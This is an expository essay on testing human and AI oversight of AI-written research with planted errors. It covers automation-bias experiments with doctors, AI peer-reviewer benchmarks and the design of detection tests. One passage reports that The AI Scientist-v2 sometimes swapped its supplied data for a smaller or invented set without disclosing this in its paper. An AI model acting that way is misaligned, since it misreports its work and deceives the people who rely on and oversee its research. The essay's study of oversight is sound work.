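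The detection rate of about a third is close to that of the *BMJ*'s reviewers, but the tasks differ so much that the similarity may be chance. The estimate is also rough, since if 7 of 20 doctors catch an error, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 59%.

For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the text unedited. At least 65% left the error in, so at least 20% must have edited something else and still sent the error. A hospital that judged vigilance by how often doctors edited AI drafts would have counted these doctors as careful.

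In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI system's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Their good opinion had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But 19 of the 20 doctors had sent at least one faulty reply, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they had checked the drafts.

Biro and colleagues suggested that the many sound drafts had lowered the doctors' vigilance. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because no group saw a higher share of faulty drafts. It also had no doctors who answered the messages unaided or checked drafts by a human colleague. Some doctors may have let the vaccination advice through because they did not know the current guidance, rather than because of automation bias.

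### Following a wrong answer

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which researchers asked 44 doctors to diagnose six fictitious cases in 75 minutes. The doctors could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

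The doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

This average understates the effect of the wrong advice, because half of the misled group's cases contained no error. If the two groups scored equally on those cases, the gap in the three faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the advice had no effect on the rest, the gap among those who consulted it was about 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7).

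All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The course did not make them immune to wrong advice, but there was no untrained group to show whether it helped. The trial also had no group working without AI, so its results only compare wrong advice with right advice. Part of the gap may come from right advice helping doctors rather than wrong advice harming them.

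Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School separated the two. They gave people problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempts them into a quick but wrong answer. One group worked alone. The other could ask a chatbot that Shaw and Nave had programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident-sounding wrong one. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people who asked the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than the group working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The gap is again 40 points, although the tasks and scoring were quite different, and 15 of those points represent harm. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

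Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, people accepted 73.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers and overruled 19.7%, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. The chatbot misled people less often than the 73.2% suggests, because many of those who accepted a wrong answer would have got such a tricky problem wrong anyway. This is also why the loss of accuracy is much smaller than the acceptance rate.

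*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people grow wary of an assistant that keeps making mistakes. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an assistant that argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

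| How often the assistant persuaded people | It had been right | It had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback soon stopped relying on the bad assistant, but those who got none did not learn to tell the two assistants apart. Jones and colleagues see no real difference between the 38% and 48% figures. Assistants were about as persuasive when arguing for a false answer as for a true one, except with people who had been very confident in their original answer.

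The researchers deliberately chose hard questions. In a pilot test with 90 students, average accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Participants therefore often had little knowledge with which to check a fluent argument. An expert reviewing a paper in their own specialty should be better able to do so.

### Recognising AI authorship and recognising error

Reviewers who suspect that an AI model wrote a text may read it more sceptically. Others may recognise the style but overlook every mistake, or find a mistake without wondering who made it. *Evaluating science* (Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT wrote 20 abstracts describing studies that never took place, one for each of 20 subfields of research on judgement and decision-making. The researchers mixed these with genuine submissions to a conference in Vienna for reviewers to judge.

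Authors who submitted to the conference were asked to review three abstracts by other people, or four if they agreed to join the experiment. The 217 who joined knew that ChatGPT had written one of their four abstracts, but not which one. Because they knew this, they were all on the lookout for AI-written text. They were probably also more interested in language models, and better at recognising their style, than the average reviewer. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers deceived nobody, unlike Bohannon or Peters and Ceci.

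The reviewers rated the abstracts on a scale from 0 to 10. For how likely an AI model was to have written them, the invented abstracts averaged 6.7 and the genuine ones 2.7. For quality, the invented abstracts averaged 4.0 and the genuine ones 6.9. The invented abstracts were written by the version of GPT-3.5 available in February 2023. Current models write far better, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

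The experiment is still useful for separating three judgements that are easy to confuse:

- **The text is AI-written.** The reviewers were fairly good at this, knowing that one abstract in four was.
- **The research is poor.** They rated the invented studies much lower, but Shcherbiak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have done so because they had guessed who wrote them. A reviewer could equally have noticed a weak design and concluded that it must be ChatGPT's.
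- **The text is false.** The researchers did not ask whether each study had taken place or which statements were wrong. They did ask how likely the findings were to replicate, but their preregistered analyses covered only authorship and quality.

A low mark for quality therefore does not show that a reviewer detected a fabrication. Sokal's article was false in places but not AI-written. The paper on "magnetic resonance audiometry" was AI-written as well as false in places, yet its reviewers did not judge it poor. Reviewers of openly AI-written research don't have to work out whether AI wrote it, but they still have to find the errors.

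Reviewers who have not been warned about AI-written text can fail to recognise it. Sheridan, Howard and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence generate scientific discussion that passes peer review for publication*, took a published paper on a hip implant and replaced its discussion and conclusion with unedited text from GPT-4. Six experienced surgeons reviewed the result without knowing the experiment's purpose. None mentioned the possibility of AI in their comments. Five recommended acceptance after major revision, and the sixth would allow resubmission.

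The surgeons gave the AI-written sections a median score of 60 out of 100, compared with about 80 for the rest of the paper. The difference was not statistically significant, but with six reviewers, only a very large difference would have been. All six later became co-authors of the study. Sheridan and colleagues planted no errors in the text, so the surgeons' failure to suspect AI is not evidence of how many errors they would have caught.

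Other studies of how well people recognize AI-written text disagree widely. *Confidence without consensus?*, a study of urology abstracts, cites earlier results ranging from intermediate accuracy to near-total failure among orthopaedic reviewers. It also cites a contest in which experienced editorial board members performed at about chance level. Results this varied would be a weak basis for estimating how well people detect errors, even if the two abilities were correlated.

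Good style can also hide errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A fabricated reference may therefore do harm beyond being false itself, because it makes the sentence it is attached to look better supported.

### Planted errors in scientific text

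*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to research review. In it, 77 people recruited from two universities had 15 minutes to summarise a popular science article of about 700 words with the help of a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include 11 small distortions of the article, and to insist that it was right if a participant objected. For example, the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, and the chatbot was to say that it flushes out cells.

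The article stayed open on the left half of the screen, so participants could find every error by comparing the two texts. Liu and colleagues recorded participants' clicks, scrolling and typing, and measured reliance by the share of the 11 errors that remained in each submitted summary. Participants who kept few errors tended to read through the article first and later make small edits to particular passages, while those who kept many scrolled through prominent parts of the page and pasted in long blocks of text near the end.

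These patterns are correlations. Careful people may both read first and catch more errors, so making everyone read first would not necessarily help. The measure also differs from a detection rate, because someone could leave out the sentence about sneezing just to save words, and so remove the error without noticing it.

Scientists have also judged complete AI-written papers that contained no planted errors. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), experts assessed three manuscripts that an AI system had written about its own experiments with human participants. They praised the clear writing and competent statistics but found occasional problems with theoretical distinctions, statistical reporting and interpretation.

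No published experiment seems to have given scientists AI-written papers or literature reviews with planted errors and counted how many they reported. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments with faulty AI output, but these used tasks such as medical searches, mazes and law school admission test problems, and measured whether people relied on the wrong answers. When researchers plant errors in scientific papers now, it is often to test machines. For example, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing tools. The detection rate for human reviewers of AI-written research is therefore unknown, and the rates from medicine are no substitute.

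### From short texts to research papers

A doctor can read a patient's message in a minute or two and can often judge the reply from memory. Checking a research paper is harder because it may contain hundreds of statements, most of which a reviewer could check only against other papers, the data or the code. The reviewer also usually has no correct version of the paper to compare it with.

Checking whether a cited work supports a claim takes much longer than checking whether the work exists. A review typically takes four to eight hours, according to research cited by Shcherbiak and colleagues. Suppose a paper has 40 references, and a reviewer needs one minute to confirm that each cited work exists and ten minutes to see whether it supports the sentence citing it. The first check takes 40 minutes in total and the second another six hours and 40 minutes, which could use up the whole review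 before the reviewer has examined the methods. A low detection rate for unsupported citations would then reflect a sensible use of time as much as undue trust in AI.

Better tools might make checking faster without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check the work of an AI agent that browses the web. In the third, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than with the old display.

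People who accepted a wrong answer in these studies often defended it by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Reviewers could easily make the same mistake with a research paper whose methods section describes a sensible plan that the code did not carry out. With the agent's full transcript, reviewers could find such errors, like the repeated training runs that Epoch AI's researchers discovered. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants already found the records of much simpler tasks long and repetitive, so many reviewers would probably not read the transcript closely.

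Expertise should help reviewers, though how much is uncertain. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with stronger reasoning ability were better at resisting wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were worse at it. But many of the doctors in both medical experiments let errors through, even though they were qualified for the task. Reviewers also know some parts of a paper better than others. A specialist in hip implants may spot a false claim about an implant but accept a faulty statistical test.

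Reviewers could be more careful than Shaw and Nave's participants, who wanted an answer and were offered one by the chatbot. Reviewers are asked to criticise a text, and lose nothing by disagreeing with it. But errors are probably rarer in what they read. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, as were 4 of the 18 drafts that the doctors checked, whereas audits found fabricated references in only about 1% of papers at AI conferences. If Biro and colleagues are right that long runs of correct text make people less vigilant, reviewers may do worse in practice than in an experiment full of errors.

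Reviewers also have less to gain from checking. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 participants, half received a 20-cent bonus for a correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The bonus and the feedback came together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered, but Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback can make a large difference without payment. Peer reviewers usually get neither, and they rarely find out what they missed unless somebody later publishes a correction.

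## Planted errors used to test AI reviewers

Human reviewers increasingly work alongside AI reviewers, which read a manuscript and write a review of it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence used them on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 conference. How well people oversee a paper then depends partly on what the AI reviewer misses. If the AI reviewer catches 70% of the errors and a person reading independently catches 30%, together they would catch 79% (1 − 0.3 × 0.7). A person who only checks the AI reviewer's comments can remove false alarms but cannot raise the detection rate above 70%.

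Researchers test AI reviewers with planted errors, much as the medical journals tested human reviewers. But a model can review each of four versions of the same paper with no memory of the others, so researchers can vary the errors more systematically.

### Four types of error at three levels of severity

The most careful of these tests is by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They took 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine learning preprints, all newer than the models' training data, and planted 357 errors in them. The errors were of four types, each at three levels of severity. These examples come from the astrophysics papers:

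| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A count of 47,279 galaxies becomes 47,269 | A 200-fold speed-up from 13 hours gives 6 minutes instead of 4 | The abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies, the body 14 |
| Citations | A figure from a cited paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | A cited observation becomes a prediction from simulations | A cited upper limit becomes a lower limit |
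| Mathematics | A coefficient doubles from 2 to 4 | A sum becomes a product | A standard formula from relativity gains a square root |
| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | An expanding phase becomes a contracting one | The abstract contradicts the body about computing costs |

A language model proposed each change. A program accepted it only if the passage to be replaced occurred exactly once in the paper, the new text differed from the original, the reference labels stayed the same and the paper still compiled. These checks prevent clumsy edits, but they cannot show that a change introduced an error.

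Each paper had a clean copy and three flawed copies. Each flawed copy contained four errors, one of each type, and the severities rotated so that each type appeared once at each severity across the three copies. Four errors is closer to the number in an ordinary paper than the 14 in each of the *BMJ*'s training-trial papers.

Three models from different companies then judged whether each review had pointed out each error. All three agreed 93.5% of the time, and in uncertain cases one of them judged again with access to the full paper. The researchers compared these judgements with a person's for only one paper.

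### Detection by type

Zubeldia and colleagues tested 12 systems, including their own, Skepthical, which combines several models with programs that recalculate numbers, check equations and download cited papers. The table compares Skepthical with two strong competitors that received similar instructions: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent that could run programs and fetch papers.

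| Field and system | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| Astrophysics: GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Astrophysics: Claude Code | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Machine learning: Skepthical | 53.3% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% |
| Machine learning: GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 81.1% |
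| Machine learning: Claude Code | 60.0% | 86.7% | 71.1% | 75.6% | 73.3% |

In astrophysics, the systems were much worse at finding citation errors than other types of error. Skepthical found 46.7% of them, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical has to open the cited papers. Claude Code could have opened them, but its records show that it never did. Human reviewers can also look up references but mostly don't, so giving them better access to the literature may not be enough.

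Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning. General knowledge of the field was enough to recognise 14 of the 45 citation errors there, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. One such error was crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper. The models also seemed to know the machine learning literature better than the astrophysics literature. A test of people would have the same problem, because an expert may recognise a false citation from memory. Testers who want to know whether reviewers open the sources need to plant errors that can be found only by reading them.

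The overall ranking is less certain than the citation result. Skepthical may have an advantage because its four parts correspond to the four types of planted error. With a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 reached 68.9% in astrophysics, not significantly below Skepthical's 70.6%.

Instructions made more difference than most of the tools. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked Claude Code in one sentence for a referee report, it read the paper and replied, finding 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, the same model with the same tools also wrote and ran 21 programs to check calculations, and it found 61.0%. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found a similar effect with two older models, whose detection rate rose from 12.1% to 22.2% when he told them to cross-check the paper's claims. A low detection rate can therefore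 mean that the reviewer, whether AI or human, was not trying to find errors.

### Grading errors by severity

Most systems found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, as they should if the errors are graded sensibly. The strongest three still found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Grading also helps to interpret a miss, since missing an abstract that contradicts the paper is much stronger evidence of careless reading than missing a small change in one number.

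Zubeldia and colleagues' scale mixes how visible an error is with how much it matters. Writing "affect" for "effect" and doubling a coefficient are both easy to overlook, but the first is harmless and the second could ruin a derivation. The medical trials divided errors into major and minor, which measured only importance. A test of people would be more informative if experts graded visibility and importance separately, because a hospital or journal mainly needs to know about errors that are both important and hard to see.

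The researchers also matched severity only within each type of error, so the labels cannot be compared across types. A "subtle" citation error may be much harder to find than a "subtle" mathematical one.

Zubeldia and colleagues also checked whether a blatant error affected the detection of other errors in the same copy. They found that the severity of the other errors made no measurable difference to whether an error was detected. Every flawed copy had four errors, so they could not test whether the presence of other errors mattered. The finding may not apply to human reviewers, who have a reason to stop once they find a fatal flaw.

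### False alarms on clean copies

A clean copy can still contain natural errors, so when a system objected to something in one, Zubeldia and colleagues had programs or panels of models decide whether the objection was right, wrong or debatable. They then divided the number of clearly wrong objections by the total number of objections. The false alarm rate used so far divides by the number of sound items instead, but the sound statements in a whole paper are hard to count.

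By this measure, Skepthical was wrong in 2.8% of its 106 objections in astrophysics and 4.0% of its 99 in machine learning. Most other systems had error rates below 10%, though three single models with detailed instructions had rates of 11.5% to 22.7% in machine learning. Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

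Measuring false objections as a share of all objections can make a system look worse when it improves. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5's false objections in machine learning fell from 12 to 9, but its total objections fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. An author who has to answer every objection would have less work with the detailed instructions.

The judges also agreed much less about false alarms than about detections. The correlation between pairs of judges was about 0.9 for detections, but only 0.32 to 0.58 for general issues. Checking whether a review mentions a recorded error is fairly simple, while deciding whether an unexpected objection is a real but minor problem or a mistake by the reviewer is often a matter of opinion.

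The ranking of AI reviewers can reverse depending on how heavily a test penalises false alarms. In *SciReview* (2026), experts planted conceptual errors in research texts. GPT-5.4 had the highest average detection rate, 62%, but its rate fell to 10% when a single false alarm disqualified a review. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under the same rule. Disqualification is too harsh for human reviewers, who would learn to mention only the problems they were certain of.

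### Errors made by leaving something out

Litvak tested the models with ten planted errors in each of ten psychology papers. They found nearly all of the errors in his first set, which made the test useless for comparing the models. He made the errors harder to find over several rounds, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. For example, he removed the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure.

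The best system, GPT-5.5 set to reason at length, caught 71 of the final 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. For one of these, Litvak had removed from a paper the details of preregistration (a public plan made before the data come in) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only those with favorable results.

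Omissions are hard to notice because no sentence on the page is wrong, so the reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain. They are also hard to plant fairly because many sound papers lack, for example, a preregistration, and a reviewer might reasonably not object to its absence. Before using omissions to test people, a tester should therefore confirm that specialists consider the missing information essential. Excluding omissions from the test would be worse, because the test would then not measure an ability in which people might complement AI reviewers.

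Combining systems also produces more comments than anyone could check in an ordinary review. The 11 systems that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. He did not measure how many of the comments were false, and he only spot-checked the planted errors and the matching of comments to them.

Rerunning a model three times uncovered no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems. But different AI reviewers still make the same criticisms more often than human reviewers do. In Kim and colleagues' study of reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, criticisms overlapped 21% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3% between pairs of human reviewers. So replacing a second human reviewer with a second AI model would probably reduce the range of problems raised.

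### Checking the planted errors themselves

A detection rate is misleading if some of the planted errors are not errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be genuine, five ambiguous and two not errors. Their best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the planted errors in 24 papers from eight fields. If 82.5% of all the planted errors were genuine, as in the inspected sample, and the system caught none of the rest, it would have caught about 87% of the genuine ones (71.6 ÷ 82.5).

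The best system did worst on small mathematical edits such as a changed sign, finding 47.3% of them, and best on flaws in experimental design or analysis, finding 85.2%. It therefore isn't safe to assume that local slips are easier to find than conceptual errors. Six models running within OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of all the errors.

Nguyen and colleagues counted an error as detected only if the review quoted the altered passage, at least roughly, and explained the planted problem. This rule makes a vague complaint unlikely to count by luck, but it would not work for omissions, which leave no passage to quote. They also used models both to plant and to filter the errors, and acknowledge that this may have favoured mistakes that models easily detect. People might find such errors harder or easier to detect.

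When Alharbi planted an error that contradicted the text, he left the contradicting evidence elsewhere in the manuscript. He also had all 145 planted errors checked to confirm that a reviewer could detect them. Without this check, a missed error could mean either that the reviewer was careless or that the error was impossible to detect.

In an earlier benchmark, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), the best model located 39.1% of planted errors when it could name ten suspicious passages. Later models quickly surpassed that result, and the rates above will probably become outdated just as fast.

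### AI-written research with and without its code

All of these tests planted errors in papers written by people. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) instead studied projects by two automated research systems, including The AI Scientist-v2. They asked an AI auditor to look for four faults: an unsuitable benchmark, leakage of test data into training, a misleading choice of metrics, and reporting only the runs that scored best on the test data. For each fault they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without. Where natural examples were scarce, they planted the fault themselves, for instance by changing the code so that the training data included the test data.

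In the version published in 2026, the auditor was right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the code and logs as well, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. Since half of the cases were sound, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 2025 preprint reported slightly lower figures but broke them down further:

| Preprint results | Manuscript alone | With code and logs |
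|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty cases detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound cases wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The extra material helped the auditor find faults and avoid false alarms. It helped most with data leakage, where correct verdicts rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper had the same kind of fault, which the system's developers found only after examining the code. In five of 20 runs on one task, the system also replaced some of the data it had received with a smaller or invented set, sometimes without mentioning this in the final paper.

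The auditor was given rules for recognising the particular fault, which is more guidance than most reviewers get. It still did little better than chance with the manuscript alone, probably because many manuscripts contained too little evidence of the fault. If people were tested on such manuscripts alone, their results would depend on how much evidence was available rather than how carefully they looked. Giving some reviewers the code and logs as well would help separate these effects, although people may not manage to read hundreds of pages of logs as a model can.

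### No contest with the *BMJ*'s reviewers

Litvak's best system caught 71% of the planted errors and the *BMJ*'s reviewers found roughly 30%, but this doesn't show that AI reviewers are more than twice as good, because the rate depends partly on which errors the tester chooses. Litvak replaced his first errors because they were too easy. If he had kept them, the best rate would have been close to 100%, and if he had planted only omissions, it would have been much lower. The *BMJ* chose different errors, in medical trials, for a different purpose.

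The reviewers also differed in how many comments they made. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, whereas the human reviews in Kim and colleagues' study contained 8.8 separate criticisms on average. A human reviewer who writes nine comments cannot list 14 planted errors, however many they notice. AI systems that write short reviews also do badly on these tests. Reviewer3, a commercial tool that makes a small number of high-priority comments, caught 26.5% of Nguyen and colleagues' errors and 30% of Litvak's.

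Kim and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, because their human and AI reviewers assessed the same papers. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those by each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human did. The AI reviewers also wrote at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. Nobody had planted errors in these papers, so the study compares the quality of the criticisms, not the share of errors that reviewers found.

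## Designing and calculating a planted-error test of oversight

No one has published a planted-error test of people reviewing AI-written research, so a tester has to borrow methods from other fields. Airports test baggage screeners with false images of weapons. A forensic laboratory in Houston slips invented cases in among the real ones. Since the 1970s, software engineers have planted bugs in programs to estimate how many real bugs their testers have missed.

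A journal or company could instead settle for a checklist. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways to test whether an organisation meets the oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. A checklist lets an auditor confirm that the organisation has appointed reviewers, trained them and given them the power to stop a paper, but it doesn't show how many errors they catch. An experiment can measure that, but designing one takes expertise.

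### Tests in airports and a forensic laboratory

Many airports use software called threat image projection, which adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether it had added that item. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added images to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew about the programme.

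The airport also had people try to carry real prohibited items through security, and the screeners found the items in 79% of these covert tests. Screeners who did better on the false images tended to do better here too, with nearly 50% higher odds of finding a smuggled item for each standard deviation in image score. But the screeners found a larger share of the false images than of the smuggled items. An airport can therefore use the image scores to compare screeners or follow their progress, but a screener who finds 90% of the images probably finds fewer than 90% of real weapons.

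*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the Houston programme. Staff in a separate quality division prepare evidence with a known answer, such as blood with a measured alcohol content, and send it in through the police property room as part of an invented case. The analysts do not know whether they are working on a real case or a test, as the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) stressed when it extended the programme. By the end of 2018, they had completed 901 test cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests.

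A perfect record could mean that the analysts are excellent or that the tests are easy. The programme was still useful because it tested the whole process. In one case that required fingerprint processing as well as a drug analysis, both the supervisor and the analyst overlooked the ticked box for fingerprints on the form. The laboratory then added a third check.

### Whose work to test, and at what stage

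A tester first has to decide whose work to test. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many outputs and has the system changed. A peer reviewer who objects to a claim in one paper is doing real-time oversight. A company that studies a thousand of its model's papers and then retrains the model is doing systemic oversight, which requires a different test.

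Who gets tested also depends on when the tester adds the error. If the tester adds a fabricated reference before submission, the journal's screening software may stop the manuscript before any reviewer sees it. That is a fair test of the journal, but to test the reviewers, the tester has to add the error after screening. The tester should also record which materials the reviewers receive, such as code or data.

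The tester must then choose which response to measure. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors but rarely revised their own ratings. An expert whose own rating was right had no reason to change it, so the lack of revisions isn't necessarily a failure. But a tester who counted only revisions would have concluded that the experts noticed almost nothing. For a research paper, the tester should record separately what the reviewer reports and what the editor does about it.

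### Drawing the errors from real AI output

The planted errors should resemble the errors the model makes on its own. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log the defects in their models' research outputs, recording how severe each defect was, what kind of human review the output received and how long the defect took to find. Testers could take errors from such logs. They can also copy faults that experts have found in AI-written papers, such as overlap between test and training data.

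These sources are biased because they contain only errors that somebody found. The errors nobody has found are probably harder to spot, so a tester who copies from a log will tend to plant errors that are too easy to spot. The discovery times in the proposed logs would help, because an error that went unnoticed for six months is a better model for a difficult planted error than one a colleague saw the same afternoon.

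The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of errors planted. Litvak drew his evenly from a list of 62 kinds, and acknowledges that nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong numbers and 20% of missing controls, their overall detection rate is 50% when the tester plants equal numbers of each, but 32% when four in five of the errors are missing controls. Reporting a separate rate for each kind lets others recalculate the average once they learn how common each kind is.

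Some of the planted errors should give no outward sign. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose output was correct, failed visibly or contained a silent defect. When they missed a silent defect, they were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem, and others had the evidence but misread it. A tester who planted only visible failures would probably have rated their oversight much higher.

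### Making the rest of the text agree

Testers should put the errors into real model outputs, because the model's style and habits of argument may affect how carefully people read. They then have to adjust everything else in the text that depends on each error. Suppose a tester changes a study's drop-out rate from 12% to 21%. If the abstract still gives 12%, reviewers can find the error by comparing two sentences. To test whether reviewers check the data, the tester has to put 21% in the abstract, the results and the table, and leave 12% only in the data file. A fabricated reference also needs a matching citation in the text, the right format and a plausible journal.

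A specialist who did not plant the error should then confirm that it is an error and that reviewers could find it with the materials they will have. The Houston laboratory had a wrong answer key because its quality division accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine while preparing it. The analyst correctly reported both drugs.

### Keeping the errors rare

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage search in which the share of targets that participants missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted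 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell a target from other items did not reliably change. All the comparisons involved visual searches for things like letters, weapons or tumours. We don't know whether rarity has the same effect on people reading research papers, though reviewers who almost never encounter fabricated references have an obvious reason to stop looking for them.

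A test with an error in every text therefore probably measures reviewers when they are unusually alert. Airports typically add false items to between 1% and 4% of bags, and by 2018 the Houston laboratory aimed for test cases to equal 5% of its monthly casework. At 5%, a tester who wants 40 planted errors, one per text, needs 800 texts. A company whose models write reports every day might produce that many in a few weeks. A small journal could need years, so it would have to pool its results with other journals or plant errors more often and accept that the measured detection rate may be too high.

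Even rare planted errors can change how people work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers then mixed in another 50 displays that all had a T, raising the share with a T to 25%, and told the students where the T was after each added display. With these additions, students found more of the Ts in the original displays. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and their improvement on each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays.

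By analogy, planting fabricated references might help reviewers catch natural ones but do little to help them notice missing controls. That improvement would be welcome, but the detection rate may fall once the programme ends. It may also come with more false alarms. When Chen and Howe added targets to raise their prevalence from 4% to 44%, participants in their more realistic experiment found more targets but also raised more false alarms.

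Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was stronger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial, perhaps because people kept learning that there had been nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the added displays, all of which contained a target. A tester who wants to keep reviewers alert should therefore tell them which planted errors they missed, but need not tell them each time they correctly pass a clean text.

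### Clean copies and scoring rules

Some reviewers should receive a clean copy of the same text so the tester can count false alarms. In the airport study, Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many for oversized liquids or electronics that passengers had not taken out. A specialist should check any unexpected objections to a clean copy before the tester counts them as false alarms.

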